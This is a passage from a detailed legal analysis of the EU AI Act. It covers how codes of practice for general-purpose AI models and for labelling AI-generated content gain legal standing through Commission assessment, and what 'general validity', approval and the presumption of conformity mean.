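The drafters of the GPAI Code made choices of this kind, for example about robots.txt, and they were private individuals. In a 2014 case, the Court allowed the European Securities and Markets Authority some discretion within tight limits, but the Authority was an EU agency that the legislature had created, and the code's drafters could not have claimed the same status.

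The answer to this objection is that the drafters held no delegated power, because their text bound nobody. If the Commission had approved it, the Commission itself would have taken the decision, given reasons for it, put it to a vote of the member states and defended it in court. Officials often start from a text somebody else has written, and *Meroni* does not forbid this.

But it matters whether the Commission examines what it adopts. The High Authority told the Court that it adopted the Brussels bodies' figures without being able to add anything to them, and the Court treated this as a true delegation. The Commission would have been in a better position, because the AI Office gave the drafters legal advice and the Commission was free to reject the result.

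Updates would have been a bigger problem, since the chairs wanted regular reviews of the code. If an approval had automatically extended to later versions, outside experts could have changed binding rules without a new Commission decision, which is much closer to what the Court condemned in 1958. The safe course would have been to approve a single dated text and repeat the procedure for each revision, but the code would then have lost some of the speed that was supposed to be its advantage over legislation.

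### Who could go to court

The courts' power to review a text depends largely on its legal force. Under Article 263 of the Treaty, an applicant can ask the EU courts to annul an EU institution's act, generally within two months. Member states, the Parliament and the Council can do so without showing that the act affects them. A company faces stricter conditions unless the act is addressed to it. Under Article 267, a national court can refer questions about the validity or meaning of an EU act to the Court of Justice.

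The GPAI Code almost certainly cannot be challenged under Article 263, because outside experts wrote it and it binds nobody. It is also doubtful that Article 267 applies, since it covers acts of the institutions and the Commission only "received" the code. The Court has been willing to interpret harmonised standards, which private bodies also write, but those have a formal place in EU law that the code lacks.

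An adequacy assessment is different because the Commission adopts it. The closest precedent is the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Belgium v Commission* (2018), about a Commission recommendation on protecting online gamblers. Belgium argued that the recommendation was a hidden directive and pointed out that the Dutch and German versions used more mandatory language. The Court refused to review it under Article 263 because recommendations have no binding force, and nothing in this one's wording, content or context indicated that the Commission intended it to be binding.

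Michal Bobek, the Advocate General (an independent adviser to the Court) in the case, had taken the opposite view. According to the law firm CMS's *Court of Justice rejects call to annul Online Gambling Guidelines*, he found many signs that the Commission meant the recommendation to have legal effects and to induce compliance. His argument has some force for codes of practice too, since a company may feel strong pressure to follow a text that its regulator has endorsed, but the Court did not accept that such pressure is enough.

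An adequacy assessment is not formally a recommendation, so the Court would look at its substance. A favourable assessment requires no one to act, so a rights-holder who thought the code too lenient would struggle to show that it had a binding effect. A finding that a labelling code is inadequate has a clearer consequence, because it allows the Commission to adopt common rules. But the Court would probably treat that finding as a preparatory step and expect applicants to challenge the common rules instead.

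The route through national courts is wider. In the Belgian case the Court confirmed that Article 267 covers "all acts of the EU institutions without exception", including non-binding ones. A national court could therefore ask the Court whether an adequacy assessment was valid if a case before it depended on the answer. Such cases are more likely for labelling codes, since national authorities supervise many of the systems concerned. Only the Commission enforces the duties on general-purpose models, so a question about the GPAI Code would have to arise in another dispute, such as a copyright claim against a provider.

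An implementing act is open to challenge by all these routes. A member state outvoted in committee could bring an action for annulment, and so could the Parliament. A provider could do so if the act was of general application, concerned it directly and needed no further measures to take effect. The Treaty includes this route so that a company need not break a rule to contest it. Binding common rules would probably meet these conditions, but an approved code might not have, because a provider that had not signed it would first have had to show that general validity changed its legal position.

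A company that misses the two-month deadline may still be able to challenge the implementing act later. Fenix appealed against its tax assessments in a British court instead of bringing an action for annulment, and that court referred the question of validity to the EU Court of Justice before the Brexit transition period ended. A model provider would more likely face a Commission fine. It could challenge the fine in the EU courts and argue, under Article 277 of the Treaty, that the implementing act behind it was unlawful.

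## What "general validity" could have meant

A provider outside the GPAI Code could have challenged an approval only if general validity changed its legal position, and the AI Act never defined the term. Three readings are possible:

- On the confirmation reading, approval only confirmed that any provider anywhere in the Union could use the code to show compliance.
- On the presumption reading, a provider that followed the approved code would have counted as complying with the duties it covered, unless someone showed otherwise.
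- On the binding reading, even providers that had never signed would have had to follow the code.

The binding reading fits the Act worst. The choice between the confirmation and presumption readings is closer, and the most convincing answer lies between them. Approval would probably have been a binding decision that the code was a suitable way to show compliance, but would not have created a presumption that any particular company had complied.

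### The phrase in data protection law

The phrase "general validity" probably comes from Article 40(9) of the General Data Protection Regulation of 2016. Under that regulation, trade associations write codes of conduct on how companies in their field should handle personal data, and a national data protection authority checks and approves them. If a code covers activities in several countries, the authority must first send the draft to the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), on which the national authorities sit. If the Board finds that the draft complies with the law, it sends its opinion to the Commission, which may then give the approved code general validity. In *What is a code of conduct and what are its benefits?*, Luxembourg's data protection authority, the CNPD, calls this last step a decision on the code's "general application".

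Approval and general validity are separate steps in data protection law, taken by different bodies. Approval alone has some effect. A company that has joined an approved code can cite its membership as one element in showing that it complies, and authorities consider membership when they set fines.

General validity adds one clear benefit, which concerns transfers of personal data out of the Union. Under Article 40(3), a foreign company not subject to the 2016 law can join a code with general validity and use it as a safeguard for the data it receives. The EDPB's guidelines on such transfers (2022) require both the national approval and the Commission's decision before a foreign company can use a code in this way. According to the English version, the company must also make binding and enforceable commitments, by contract or a similar instrument, to apply the code's safeguards. The Bavarian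 authority, BayLDA, also concludes from the wording of Article 40(3) that probably only codes with general validity can serve this purpose. SRIW and SCOPE Europe, two organisations that promote and monitor industry codes, agree that a code needs general validity to be used for transfers, and have asked for a procedure without "unreasonable delays".

None of this makes a code compulsory. Article 40(3) describes companies both inside and outside the Union as adhering to codes, and under Article 40(4) the body that monitors a code checks only the companies "which undertake to apply it". If the drafters of the AI Act used "general validity" in the same sense, providers could still have chosen whether to join a generally valid code of practice.

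But "general validity" lost its main use when the drafters of the AI Act borrowed the phrase. The Act has no equivalent of the rules on data transfers that gave the status its purpose, and it already applies to foreign providers that put their models on the Union market.

Practice under the 2016 law does not clarify what "general validity" means, because the Commission appears never to have granted it to a code of conduct. The Belgian and French authorities approved two codes for cloud companies in 2021, and both operate across the Union without general validity. The EDPB's general guidelines on codes cover the Commission's role in less than a page.

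### Whether approval would only have confirmed the code

The main problem with the confirmation reading is that providers didn't need the confirmation. Article 56(7) of the 2024 text, reproduced on ai-act-law.eu, already allowed the AI Office to invite all providers of general-purpose models to adhere to a code. Providers also didn't have to worry that one country would accept the code and another reject it, since only the Commission enforces the duties on these models.

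Courts prefer interpretations that give each provision some effect. The Commission would hardly have needed a binding act and a committee vote to repeat that a voluntary document was open to everyone, which suggests that approval was meant to change something.

Approval could have bound the authorities rather than every provider. The Commission can revise an adequacy assessment by publishing a new one, but to withdraw an approval it would have had to adopt another implementing act, with another vote by the member states. A company that had spent a year adapting its procedures to the code would therefore have had some protection against a sudden change of mind. That effect is modest, but it is enough to give the clause a purpose.

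General validity would have been more useful for labelling codes, because national authorities could have disagreed about them. But the old Article 50(7) did not mention general validity, so it is uncertain whether an approved labelling code would have had it.

Official explanations in 2025 were close to the confirmation reading. In its questions and answers on the GPAI Code, the Commission said that approval by implementing act would give the code general validity, and that providers could then demonstrate compliance by adhering to it. A Portuguese government page, *Secondary Legislation / Implementing Acts*, describes the purpose of approval in similar terms. But in guidelines published in July 2025, the Commission accepted that providers could demonstrate compliance through a code that the AI Office and the AI Board had assessed as adequate. This gave an adequate code the effect that the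 Commission had elsewhere linked to approval, so general validity would add very little.

The clause may have been almost redundant. The negotiators wrote the chapter on general-purpose models in a hurry and borrowed from older laws, so the usual assumption that every phrase serves a purpose is weaker here than in a carefully drafted text.

### Whether approval would have created a presumption

The legal scholar Martin Ebers argued in Verfassungsblog's *When Guidance Becomes Overreach* (2025), when the code was still in its third draft, that providers who followed it would be presumed to conform with the law once the Commission had adopted it by implementing act, much as they are when they follow a harmonised standard. He accepted that providers could in theory comply by other means, but expected the code to shape how the Commission interpreted and enforced their duties. He also expected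 the Court of Justice to treat the code as part of EU law, as it does harmonised standards.

Ebers relied on the second sentences of Articles 53(4) and 55(2), but these attach the presumption only to harmonised standards. His prediction about enforcement may well be right, but a code can strongly influence a regulator without creating a presumption.

A better argument for this reading is that the code was meant to stand in for harmonised standards until they existed. The Commission does not normally need a committee vote to publish the reference to a standard, but it would have needed one to approve the code. It would be strange for the code to have less legal effect than a standard after passing a stricter political check.

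However, the legislators wrote a presumption into another part of the Act. Article 41 lets the Commission use an implementing act, under the same examination procedure, to adopt common specifications, which are technical rules for cases where suitable standards are lacking. The article expressly grants a presumption of conformity to providers that follow them. Article 56(6) had no such sentence. The simplest explanation is that the legislators did not intend an approved code to have this effect, although they may not have thought about it.

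Swiss data protection law shows that the arrangement would have been workable. According to FDPIC's *Codes of Conduct* (2024), professional and industry associations can submit their codes to the federal data protection commissioner for an opinion. A positive opinion creates a presumption that the conduct defined in the code complies with the law. Since this presumption requires no binding act, the binding form of the Commission's approval is only weak evidence that a presumption was intended.

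### Whether approval would have bound outsiders

The binding reading has a strict and a milder version. Under the strict version, every measure in the code would have become a legal duty for every provider the code covered. Under the milder version, which has some support in academic commentary, the legal duties would still have been those in Articles 53 and 55, but following the code would have become the only accepted way to meet them. The practical result would have been nearly the same, because a provider that took a different approach could not have shown that it complied.

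The best argument for either version starts from recital 117, which presents approval and common rules as alternatives. If approval had no effect on outsiders, a bad code could have led to common rules for the whole market while a good one led to none. The legislators may have wanted uniform rules in both cases, with the only difference being who wrote them. But it is just as sensible to keep binding rules in reserve in case the voluntary approach fails, and to leave companies some freedom if it succeeds.

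Labour law is the clearest model of how a privately negotiated text can bind people who never agreed to it. In Germany, the labour ministry can declare a collective agreement generally binding at the joint request of the union and the employers' side. The ministry must consider this to be in the public interest, and a committee with equal numbers from employers' and workers' organisations must agree. The agreement then applies to employers in the sector that did not sign it. In France, the labour minister can extend a sector's agreement to all employers within its scope and leave out clauses that conflict with the law.

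The EU has a similar procedure. Under Article 155 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, employers' organisations and unions can conclude an agreement at Union level and jointly ask the Council to implement it by a decision, on a proposal from the Commission. In 1996 the Council used this procedure to turn an agreement on parental leave into a directive. UEAPME, an association of small businesses that had not taken part in the negotiations, challenged the directive in court and lost in 1998. But the court held that the Commission and the Council must check whether the signatories are sufficiently representative. Parliament has no vote in this procedure, so the democratic legitimacy that its vote would normally provide has to come from the representativeness of the signatories.

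The approval clause lacked nearly all of these features. It did not require a request from the companies concerned or a test of whether the code's supporters represented the industry, and did not describe any effect on outsiders. The drafters of the GPAI Code were independent experts, so they had no mandate to negotiate for providers as an employers' association does for its members. A committee vote would have supplied some legitimacy, but it is hard to believe that legislators who wanted to bind outsiders would have left out every condition that labour law sets for doing so.

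French financial law has a more limited arrangement. Under *Article L612-29-1 of the French Monetary and Financial Code*, a professional association can ask the banking and insurance supervisor to approve its code on marketing and customer protection. Once the approval is published, the code applies to all of the association's members, presumably including those that opposed it, but not to companies outside the association. Here too, the statute specifies who becomes subject to the code, even though the effect is narrower than the one the binding reading would give to the undefined term "general validity".

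### Other means of compliance

Article 53(4) is the main textual obstacle to the binding reading. Its third sentence requires providers that neither adhere to "an approved code of practice" nor comply with a harmonised standard to demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance" for the Commission to assess. Article 55(2) repeats the rule for models with systemic risk. Providers could not have relied on such alternatives if an approved code had bound them all.

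The strength of this argument depends on what "approved" means. If it means approved by implementing act, the two articles contradict the binding reading, since they allow other methods even when the code has general validity. But "approved" may only mean that the authorities have assessed the code as adequate. The 2016 data protection law supports this interpretation by treating approval and general validity as separate steps, and the Commission's guidelines of July 2025 are consistent with it. In that case, the right to use other methods would apply to any adequate code, and a defender of the binding reading could argue that general validity removes that right.

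The German and French versions of the Act favour the direct contradiction. All the language versions of an EU law are equally authentic, so a court would compare them. In the German version (European Union, 2024), Article 56(6) uses the verb *genehmigen* for the Commission's power to approve a code, and Article 53(4) refers to a *genehmigten* code. The French version (European Union, 2024) uses *approuver* and *approuvé* in these articles. The English text also uses the same verb in both.

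Even if "approved" only means "assessed as adequate", the binding reading still needs "general validity" to create an exception to Articles 53(4) and 55(2), and neither article mentions one. An implementing act cannot amend the Act, so the exception would have to come from the phrase "general validity" itself. A court would probably want clearer words before removing a choice that the legislators expressly gave companies.

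The German and French versions of the Act support the same reading, because neither uses its language's standard legal term for binding outsiders to an agreement. The German version lets the Commission give the code *allgemeine Gültigkeit*, the same term as in the German text of the 2016 law (JUSLINE, *Artikel 40 Verhaltensregeln*). A collective agreement that binds outsiders is instead called *allgemeinverbindlich*, or "generally binding". The French version has *validité générale*, whereas French labour law refers to the "extension" of an agreement and to making it compulsory.

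Some evidence points the other way. Under Article 288 of the Treaty, an EU regulation has "general application", in German *allgemeine Geltung*, a near-synonym of *allgemeine Gültigkeit*. But a separate sentence of that article makes a regulation binding in its entirety, so general application does not seem to include binding force by itself. The German and French verbs for giving the code its status, *verleihen* and *conférer*, both mean "to confer", which counts slightly against the idea that approval merely confirmed something already true.

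The German text of Article 56 uses three names for the same document: *Praxisleitfaden* in most places, *Kodex* in paragraph 7 and *Verhaltenskodex* in paragraph 9. The translators may not have chosen the words for the code's legal status with great care either, so an argument about that status should not rely too heavily on single words.

### A provider that refuses to sign

Suppose a company has a model with systemic risk and refuses to sign the GPAI Code. It writes its own risk framework, reviews it every 18 months, and has an internal team evaluate the model. Signatories must review their frameworks every 12 months and, unless an exception applies, have outsiders evaluate the model. Suppose also that no exception applies, that the Commission approved the code in early 2026, and that it examines the company two years later.

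| Reading | Can the company keep its own methods? | What would count as a breach? |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmation | Yes, if it shows that they are adequate | Falling short of Article 55 itself |
| Presumption | Yes, if it shows that they are adequate | Falling short of Article 55 itself, but a rival that follows the code is presumed to comply |
| Binding | No | Missing the 12-month review or omitting the external evaluation |

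On the confirmation reading, the Commission could still object to the 18-month interval, but it would have to explain why 18 months is too long for this model and these risks, not simply point to the code. The company might answer that it also reviews the framework whenever the model changes significantly.

The presumption reading would leave the company's duties unchanged but put it at a disadvantage to competitors that followed the code. If a competitor's model turned out to have the same weakness, the Commission would first have to overcome the presumption in that competitor's favour. The company might also have benefited without signing the code. The presumption for harmonised standards depends on complying with the standard and requires no signature. If an approved code had worked the same way, the company could have followed the code's cybersecurity measures, claimed the presumption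 for that duty, and kept its own methods for everything else.

On the binding reading, the company would be in breach in the thirteenth month, even if its internal team's evaluations were better than those of every signatory. With a worldwide annual turnover of €10 billion, it could face a fine of up to €300 million.

It would have good grounds to contest such a fine. Article 101 allows the Commission to fine providers that infringe the provisions of the Act, and does not list breach of a code as a separate ground. EU law also requires penalties to have a clear basis, so that companies can know in advance what they must do. A company that read Article 55(2) in 2026 would have seen that it could comply by other adequate means. It would have found no warning in the code either, because the code's measures are commitments by "Signatories".

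### The view of the 2026 legislators

Recital 41 of the amending regulation, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), is the closest thing to an official view of the clause. In it, legislators dismissed approval as unnecessary because codes have little legal effect. They would hardly have done so if they believed that approval could bind the whole industry. The recital also counts against the presumption reading, but less strongly, because it describes codes without approval.

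A court would give the 2026 recital some weight but would not treat it as decisive. It would interpret the 2024 clause from its wording, context and purpose, and a later legislature's belief about an earlier law is at most indirect evidence of these. Parliament's membership had also changed, since the Parliament that voted for the AI Act in March 2024 was replaced after the June elections, and the new one adopted the amendments. The legislators of 2026 could have defined general validity in a binding, retroactive provision, but they repealed the power and gave their view only in the recital.

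The repeal did settle what an "approved" code means in Articles 53(4) and 55(2). The amending regulation left both provisions unchanged, although the Commission can no longer approve a code by implementing act. The word now makes sense only if it means a code that the Commission has assessed as adequate, as recital 41 implies. A provider that does not adhere to an adequate code must therefore still show the Commission that its own methods are good enough.

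## How the Commission assesses whether a code is adequate

Since the repeal, a code of practice can get official standing only through a Commission assessment that it is adequate. Providers can then rely on the code to demonstrate compliance. If the Commission finds the code inadequate, it may write common rules instead. The Commission has completed two assessments so far, of the GPAI Code in August 2025 and of the labelling code in July 2026. Both were favourable and took place under the old procedure.

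### Who assesses a code, and how

Under the 2024 wording of Article 56(6), which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, the AI Office and the AI Board assessed a code together and had to publish "their assessment". The Act had no rule for what would happen if they disagreed, but a code that the Board had rejected could hardly have counted as adequate.

The Commission now decides alone, "taking utmost account of the opinion of the Board". It must therefore get the Board's opinion and consider it seriously, but may depart from it. EU telecoms law uses the same phrase for certain Commission recommendations, which national regulators may decline to follow if they give reasons. Article 56(6) does not mention reasons, but the Commission would struggle to show that it had taken utmost account of the Board's opinion if it overruled the Board without explaining why.

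The Commission must publish its own assessment. The amended text in the European Union's 2026 regulation does not require anyone to publish the Board's opinion, so a disagreement between the Board and the Commission might not become public. The assessment also has no deadline.

The order of the steps also has to change. In both assessments so far, the Commission gave its view before the Board did. The Board must now give its opinion first, so that the Commission can take account of it.

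Both times, the Commission issued its assessment as an opinion, which has no binding force under the EU treaties. Lawyers sometimes call such an assessment an "adequacy decision", as the law firm Reed Smith (2026) does for the labelling code. That term is misleading because in data protection law an adequacy decision is a binding implementing act, by which the Commission finds that a foreign country protects personal data well enough.

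### What the Commission has to assess

The Act now has a different test for each kind of code. For general-purpose models, the test under Article 56(6) is whether the codes "cover the obligations" in Articles 53 and 55. For labelling codes, the test under the new Article 50(7) is whether adherence to the code "is adequate to ensure compliance" with Article 50(2) and (4).

The labelling test looks stricter than the one for general-purpose models. A code can cover a duty with even a weak measure, but adherence ensures compliance only if a company that does everything in the code also meets the legal duty. However, Article 56(6) also refers to the "adequacy" of codes for general-purpose models, so a token measure on each duty should not be enough there either.

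Article 56(4) adds criteria for the drafting stage, which the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025) lists. A code should have clear objectives, measures suited to achieving them and, where appropriate, performance indicators. It should also take account of everyone with an interest in it, including the people AI affects. The Commission's first opinion drew on these criteria too.

### The assessment of the GPAI Code

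The Commission published its opinion on the GPAI Code on 1 August 2025, 22 days after the code appeared and one day before the duties began to apply. It found that the code "adequately covers" Articles 53 and 55, according to CADE's *EU Commission endorses General-Purpose AI Code of Practice as tool for compliance*, a summary by a civil society project on digital policy.

The Commission seems to have assessed the code mainly by matching its twelve commitments to the provisions of the Act. Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission and AI Board determined General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence Code of Practice*, an entry in a database of technology regulation, mentions the documentation that Annex XI requires, serious incident reporting under Article 55(1)(c) and cybersecurity under Article 55(1)(d). The Commission also found that the code had clear objectives and practical tools, such as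 the Model Documentation Form and the appendices on types of systemic risk.

The first of the opinion's two reservations was that the code has no formal performance indicators. The Commission accepted this because signatories commit to reporting, especially on systemic risk, and it considered this adequate for current implementation. That was reasonable for a code nobody had used yet, but the lack of indicators makes later evaluation harder. If a signatory reports that it has tightened access to its model's weights, for example, the Commission learns what the company did but has no agreed measure of whether theft has become less likely.

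The second reservation was that taking part in the code does not replace a provider's obligations under other EU law, particularly copyright law. A provider could follow every measure in the Copyright chapter, and so have a good case that it has the policy Article 53 requires, but still lose a lawsuit over a particular set of books.

The Board assessed the code separately and reached the same conclusion. By 4 August the European Commission had stated on its page on the code that both it and the Board had confirmed the code as "an adequate voluntary tool" for demonstrating compliance. The page already listed 26 signatories of the whole code. The Commission had asked existing providers to sign before 1 August, so those that did signed before they knew the result of the assessments.

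### The assessment of the labelling code

Six independent experts led the drafting of the labelling code, with at least 187 participants, according to the European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*. Work began in September 2025, and the final text came out on 10 June 2026. This time the Commission made signatures conditional on a favourable assessment, so companies that signed early would not have been committed if the code had failed the assessment.

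On 8 July the Commission issued an opinion that the code adequately covers Article 50(2), (4) and (5) and helps to put them into practice. The Board agreed the next day, as the Portuguese law firm Morais Leitão reports in *Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026). The new Article 50(7) does not require the Commission to assess paragraph 5, which says that people must receive the information clearly and no later than their first exposure to the content.

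The Board noted that the code's eight commitments cover both companies that provide AI systems and those that use them to make deepfakes or certain texts. According to *EC unveils final Code of Practice on AI-generated content*, a note to members from the trade association European Outdoor Group, the main reservation was that adherence is not conclusive evidence of compliance, and authorities may still examine what a company does.

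The amending regulation and the Commission's opinion are both dated 8 July, but the repeal took effect 19 days later, so the power to approve codes was still in the Act when the Commission and the Board finished their assessments. The European Commission's *Signing the Code of Practice on transparency of AI-generated content* (2026) still described approval by implementing act as an option.

Approving the code through an implementing act was hardly practical. The approval clause for labelling codes did not yet apply, so the Commission would probably have had to rely on the general wording of Article 56(6). The committee usually gets 14 days' notice of a draft, which would have left five days for everything else. There is no sign that the Commission tried.

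The Commission's guidance for signatories also states that a single assessment under the new procedure will have "the same legal effects" as the two assessments under the old one. If that is right, approval was never needed for companies to rely on the code, and the Commission does not need to repeat the July assessment. A cautious lawyer might object that the Commission gave its opinion before the Board did and under a differently worded test. The Commission could address both points by asking the Board for an opinion and publishing a new assessment.

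### Coverage and substance

Both opinions go somewhat beyond a checklist, but they assess the code's text and not its results. This limits what they can establish, particularly for the Safety and Security chapter. The code covers the duty to mitigate systemic risks by having each signatory define its own risk tiers and criteria for acceptable risk. The AI Office has to examine each signatory's framework separately to determine whether those criteria are strict enough.

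The labelling code has a similar problem. Article 50(2) requires marks that are effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as far as technically feasible. Reed Smith says providers have until 2 February 2027 to implement an interoperable way of detecting watermarks, which are signals hidden in AI-generated content. Article 50 contains no such date, so it presumably comes from the code. If so, the Commission found the code adequate about seven months before providers had to implement one of its main technical measures, when it could judge whether the plan was sensible but not whether it worked.

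The coverage test also sets no maximum, so a code that covered everything in Articles 53 and 55 and demanded much more would still pass. The favourable opinion of August 2025 therefore does not settle the industry complaint that parts of the GPAI Code, such as external evaluation, go beyond the Act. The Commission denies that the code creates or extends any obligations, but its reason is that the code is voluntary, which would be true whatever the code contained. The labelling code handles this better because it separates the measures the law requires from the optional ones.

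### When models change faster than the code

The AI Office has said that it will review each code at least every two years, so the first review of the GPAI Code is due by the summer of 2027 and that of the labelling code by the summer of 2028. New technology, new risks or experience with enforcement could prompt an earlier update. The Act itself only requires the AI Office to encourage and facilitate reviews "as appropriate" (Article 56(8)).

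AI changes a lot in two years, and the European Commission acknowledges that this pace is a challenge for the code. The Safety and Security chapter is less likely to become outdated than it might seem, because much of it sets procedures and leaves the technical content to the companies. If a signatory's new model has a dangerous capability that nobody foresaw in 2025, the signatory must still assess the risk and update its framework. More specific measures, such as the copyright commitments tied to robots.txt, will become outdated sooner.

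Between reviews, the AI Office can issue guidance on the code and explain it to signatories. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* (Uuk, Future of Life Institute, 2026) describes the AI Office's fourth meeting with the Signatory Taskforce, a group of companies that have signed the GPAI Code, on 17 July 2026. They discussed "marginal-risk" clauses, under which a company could consider releasing a less safe model if competitors had begun to do so. The AI Office told them that a company could invoke such a clause only in exceptional circumstances, with proper evidence and procedural safeguards.

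That is one of the most important questions a safety framework can raise, and the AI Office answered it without changing the code or asking for a new assessment. This is a quick way to keep a code current, but member states have no formal role in it. Over several years, such answers could change what the code means in practice while the original assessment stayed in place.

According to its FAQ, the European Commission will send signatories the text of any formal update and invite them to sign it, so an update does not bind them automatically. If the AI Office published a stricter Safety and Security chapter in 2027, for example, the new text would need its own assessment, because the Commission has assessed only the 2025 version. Signatories that declined the new chapter could still cite the August 2025 opinion, unless the Commission had revised it.

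### Whether the Commission can withdraw an assessment

The Commission can almost certainly change an assessment later, although the Act does not mention withdrawing one and assessments have no expiry date. Article 56(6) requires the Commission to monitor regularly whether the codes achieve their objectives, which would have little point if it could not act on what it finds. CADE reports that the 2025 opinion does not rule out a later reassessment.

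The Commission would have to ask the Board for its opinion and publish a new assessment, but it would not need a vote by the member states. It could probably also find a single chapter inadequate, since different experts wrote the chapters of the GPAI Code and providers can sign them separately.

The obstacles to withdrawing an assessment are mostly practical. There is still no harmonised standard for general-purpose models, so withdrawal would leave providers without any officially recognised way to demonstrate compliance until something replaced the code. The Commission would therefore have good reason to revise a failing code first and withdraw its assessment only if that did not work. The Act gives providers no notice period before a withdrawal, but a provider that had followed the code until then would have a strong argument against a fine for the earlier period.

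### The Commission as organiser and judge

Through the AI Office, the Commission organised the consultations on both codes and chose the experts who wrote them. It then judged the results. It also had an interest in a favourable outcome. Its own process was already late, and a negative opinion on 1 August 2025 would have left companies without a recognised code the day before their duties began.

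The Commission's published answers on the GPAI Code do not address this criticism directly, but they include facts that could support a reply. Independent experts led the drafting after wide consultation, and the member states took part through the Board, which also assessed the finished code. The experts' independence is a good answer to the suspicion that the Commission wrote the code itself, but a weaker one to the concern that the Commission has an interest in the result.

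The Board's assessment is the better safeguard, although governments had also been involved in the drafting. But the 2026 amendments reduced the Board's role from joint assessor to adviser, so this safeguard is weaker now than when the Commission and the Board assessed the two codes. EU data protection law separates writing a code from approving it more clearly, because a trade association writes the code of conduct and a public authority decides whether to approve it.

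Because the AI Office is involved early, it can point out gaps while the drafters can still fix them. That may be why both opinions were favourable and came within a month of the final text. But this early involvement also makes a favourable opinion weak evidence of a code's quality. Better evidence would come from evaluating how signatories have used the code, a task the Act gives to the Commission and the Board.

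## What relying on a code does, compared with a presumption of conformity

Once the Commission has found a code adequate, a provider of a general-purpose model can rely on it to demonstrate compliance with the AI Act. A provider that follows a harmonised standard gets a presumption of conformity, which is stronger. No such standard exists yet for these models, so signing the GPAI Code currently gives a provider the best legal position available. But the Commission can still find that a provider has broken the law, even if it followed the whole code.

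### Articles 53(4) and 55(2) clause by clause

Article 53(4) has three sentences, and Article 55(2) repeats them almost word for word for models with systemic risk.

Under the first sentence, providers "may rely on codes of practice" to demonstrate compliance until a harmonised standard is published. The code is therefore a way to prove compliance and does not change the duties. The sentence covers only the duties in Articles 53(1) and 55(1), so a provider could not rely on the code to defend a failure to notify the Commission of a model with systemic risk or to appoint a representative in the Union.

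The time limit in this sentence is better read as ending reliance only for the duties a standard covers. Read literally, it would let a single narrow standard on cybersecurity end reliance on the whole Safety and Security chapter. Article 56(8) supports the narrower reading because it directs the AI Office to encourage the adaptation of codes "in light of emerging standards", which would have little point if the first standard made the codes useless.

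The second sentence grants the presumption of conformity to providers that comply with harmonised standards, "to the extent that those standards cover those obligations". Article 40(1) also requires that the Official Journal has published a reference to the standard. Neither the second sentence nor Article 40(1) mentions codes.

Under the third sentence, providers that do not adhere to an approved code "or" do not comply with a harmonised standard must demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance" for the Commission to assess. No harmonised standard exists, so on a literal reading every provider would have to demonstrate alternative means, and signing the code would achieve nothing. The sentence must mean providers that do neither. It does not require the Commission's approval in advance, so a company with its own methods can release a model and defend those methods afterwards.

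### What a presumption does to the burden of proof

A legal presumption lets someone prove a difficult point by proving an easier one. It is hard to prove that a model's cybersecurity is "adequate", but fairly easy to prove that the company took the steps listed in a standard. Once the company proves this, the law treats the model's cybersecurity as adequate, and anyone who disagrees has to prove otherwise.

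The Court of Justice explained in *Public.Resource.Org* (2024) that anyone challenging a presumption of conformity must show that the product does not meet the standard or that the standard is defective. Under the AI Act, a challenger can also argue that the standard does not cover the duty in question. The EU's 2012 regulation on standardisation lets a member state or the Parliament formally object to a standard, and the Commission can then withdraw or restrict the standard's reference in the Official Journal.

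A company that follows a code gives the Commission evidence of compliance, which the Commission weighs along with everything else it knows. This does not shift the burden of proof as a presumption of conformity does, so the Commission can conclude that the evidence is not enough without first proving that the code is defective.

The difference is smaller when the Commission wants to impose a fine. EU law requires it to prove an infringement whether or not the company signed a code, and Article 101 also requires it to find that the company acted intentionally or negligently. It would be hard to call a company negligent for carefully following a code that the Commission had publicly found adequate.

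The presumption would matter more where fault is irrelevant. Under Article 93, the Commission can request that a provider take measures to comply with Article 53, even if the provider acted in good faith. It could make that request of a provider that had fully followed the code. If the provider had followed a harmonised standard instead, the Commission would first have to rebut the presumption.

### When a voluntary standard is part of EU law

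Harmonised standards are voluntary and written by private bodies, but the Court of Justice treats them as part of EU law. The leading case, *James Elliott* (2016), arose from cracks in a Dublin youth centre. The builder, James Elliott Construction, blamed stone supplied by Irish Asphalt that contained pyrite, a mineral that can swell. The stone was supposed to meet an Irish standard that reproduced a European one, and the Irish Supreme Court asked whether the Court of Justice could interpret such a standard.

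The Court held that it could. The Commission had requested the standard and supervised its development, and the standard had no legal effect until the Commission published its reference. A judge also had to read the standard to know whether a product benefited from the presumption. Manufacturers could still prove compliance by other means, but the Court found that this did not change the standard's status.

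The Court also limited the presumption to its purpose, which was to let manufacturers sell construction products across the Union. The presumption did not settle whether the stone was fit for use under Irish sales law. By the same logic, a provider that followed a future standard for AI models could still lose a contract dispute with a customer.

In *Public.Resource.Org*, two non-profits asked the Commission for copies of four standards, three of them on toy safety. The Commission refused to provide them to protect the copyright of the standards bodies, which sell the texts. The Court annulled the refusal because people must be able to read the law that applies to them. It noted that proving compliance without the standard can be so difficult and expensive that companies have little choice but to use it.

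The GPAI Code is free to read, but the two rulings raise the question of whether it is also part of EU law. It resembles a harmonised standard in that the Commission organised the drafting and providers can rely on it only after a favourable assessment. But it grants no presumption of conformity, which was central to both rulings, so it is probably not part of EU law in the sense that a harmonised standard is.

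A court may still have to interpret a code of practice. Article 101 requires the Commission to consider commitments made in codes when it sets a fine, and gives the Court of Justice unlimited jurisdiction to cancel, reduce or increase the fine. Judges reviewing a signatory's fine would need to know what the signatory had promised.

Some analysts already interpret the code the way lawyers interpret legislation. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) examines Commitment 8, on who inside a company is responsible for managing systemic risk. It interprets the commitment by its ordinary wording, context and purpose, and applies general principles of EU law such as proportionality. It also gives companies a detailed checklist for allocating the four responsibilities the code names, including risk ownership and risk assurance. The checklist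 is not binding, though a signatory would be wise to have a reason for not following it.

### Standards for general-purpose models in late 2026

The Commission had still not requested a standard for general-purpose models by October 2026. Under Article 40(2), it must issue requests "without undue delay", but it must issue requests on the duties of model providers only "as applicable", which gives it some discretion to wait.

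The 2026 amending regulation did not remove this duty. It inserted a passage in Article 40(2) about standards for high-risk AI systems, and Osborne Clarke notes some doubt about whether it replaces the old text. In the official version from the European Parliament and Council, the subparagraph "is added", so the old text remains.

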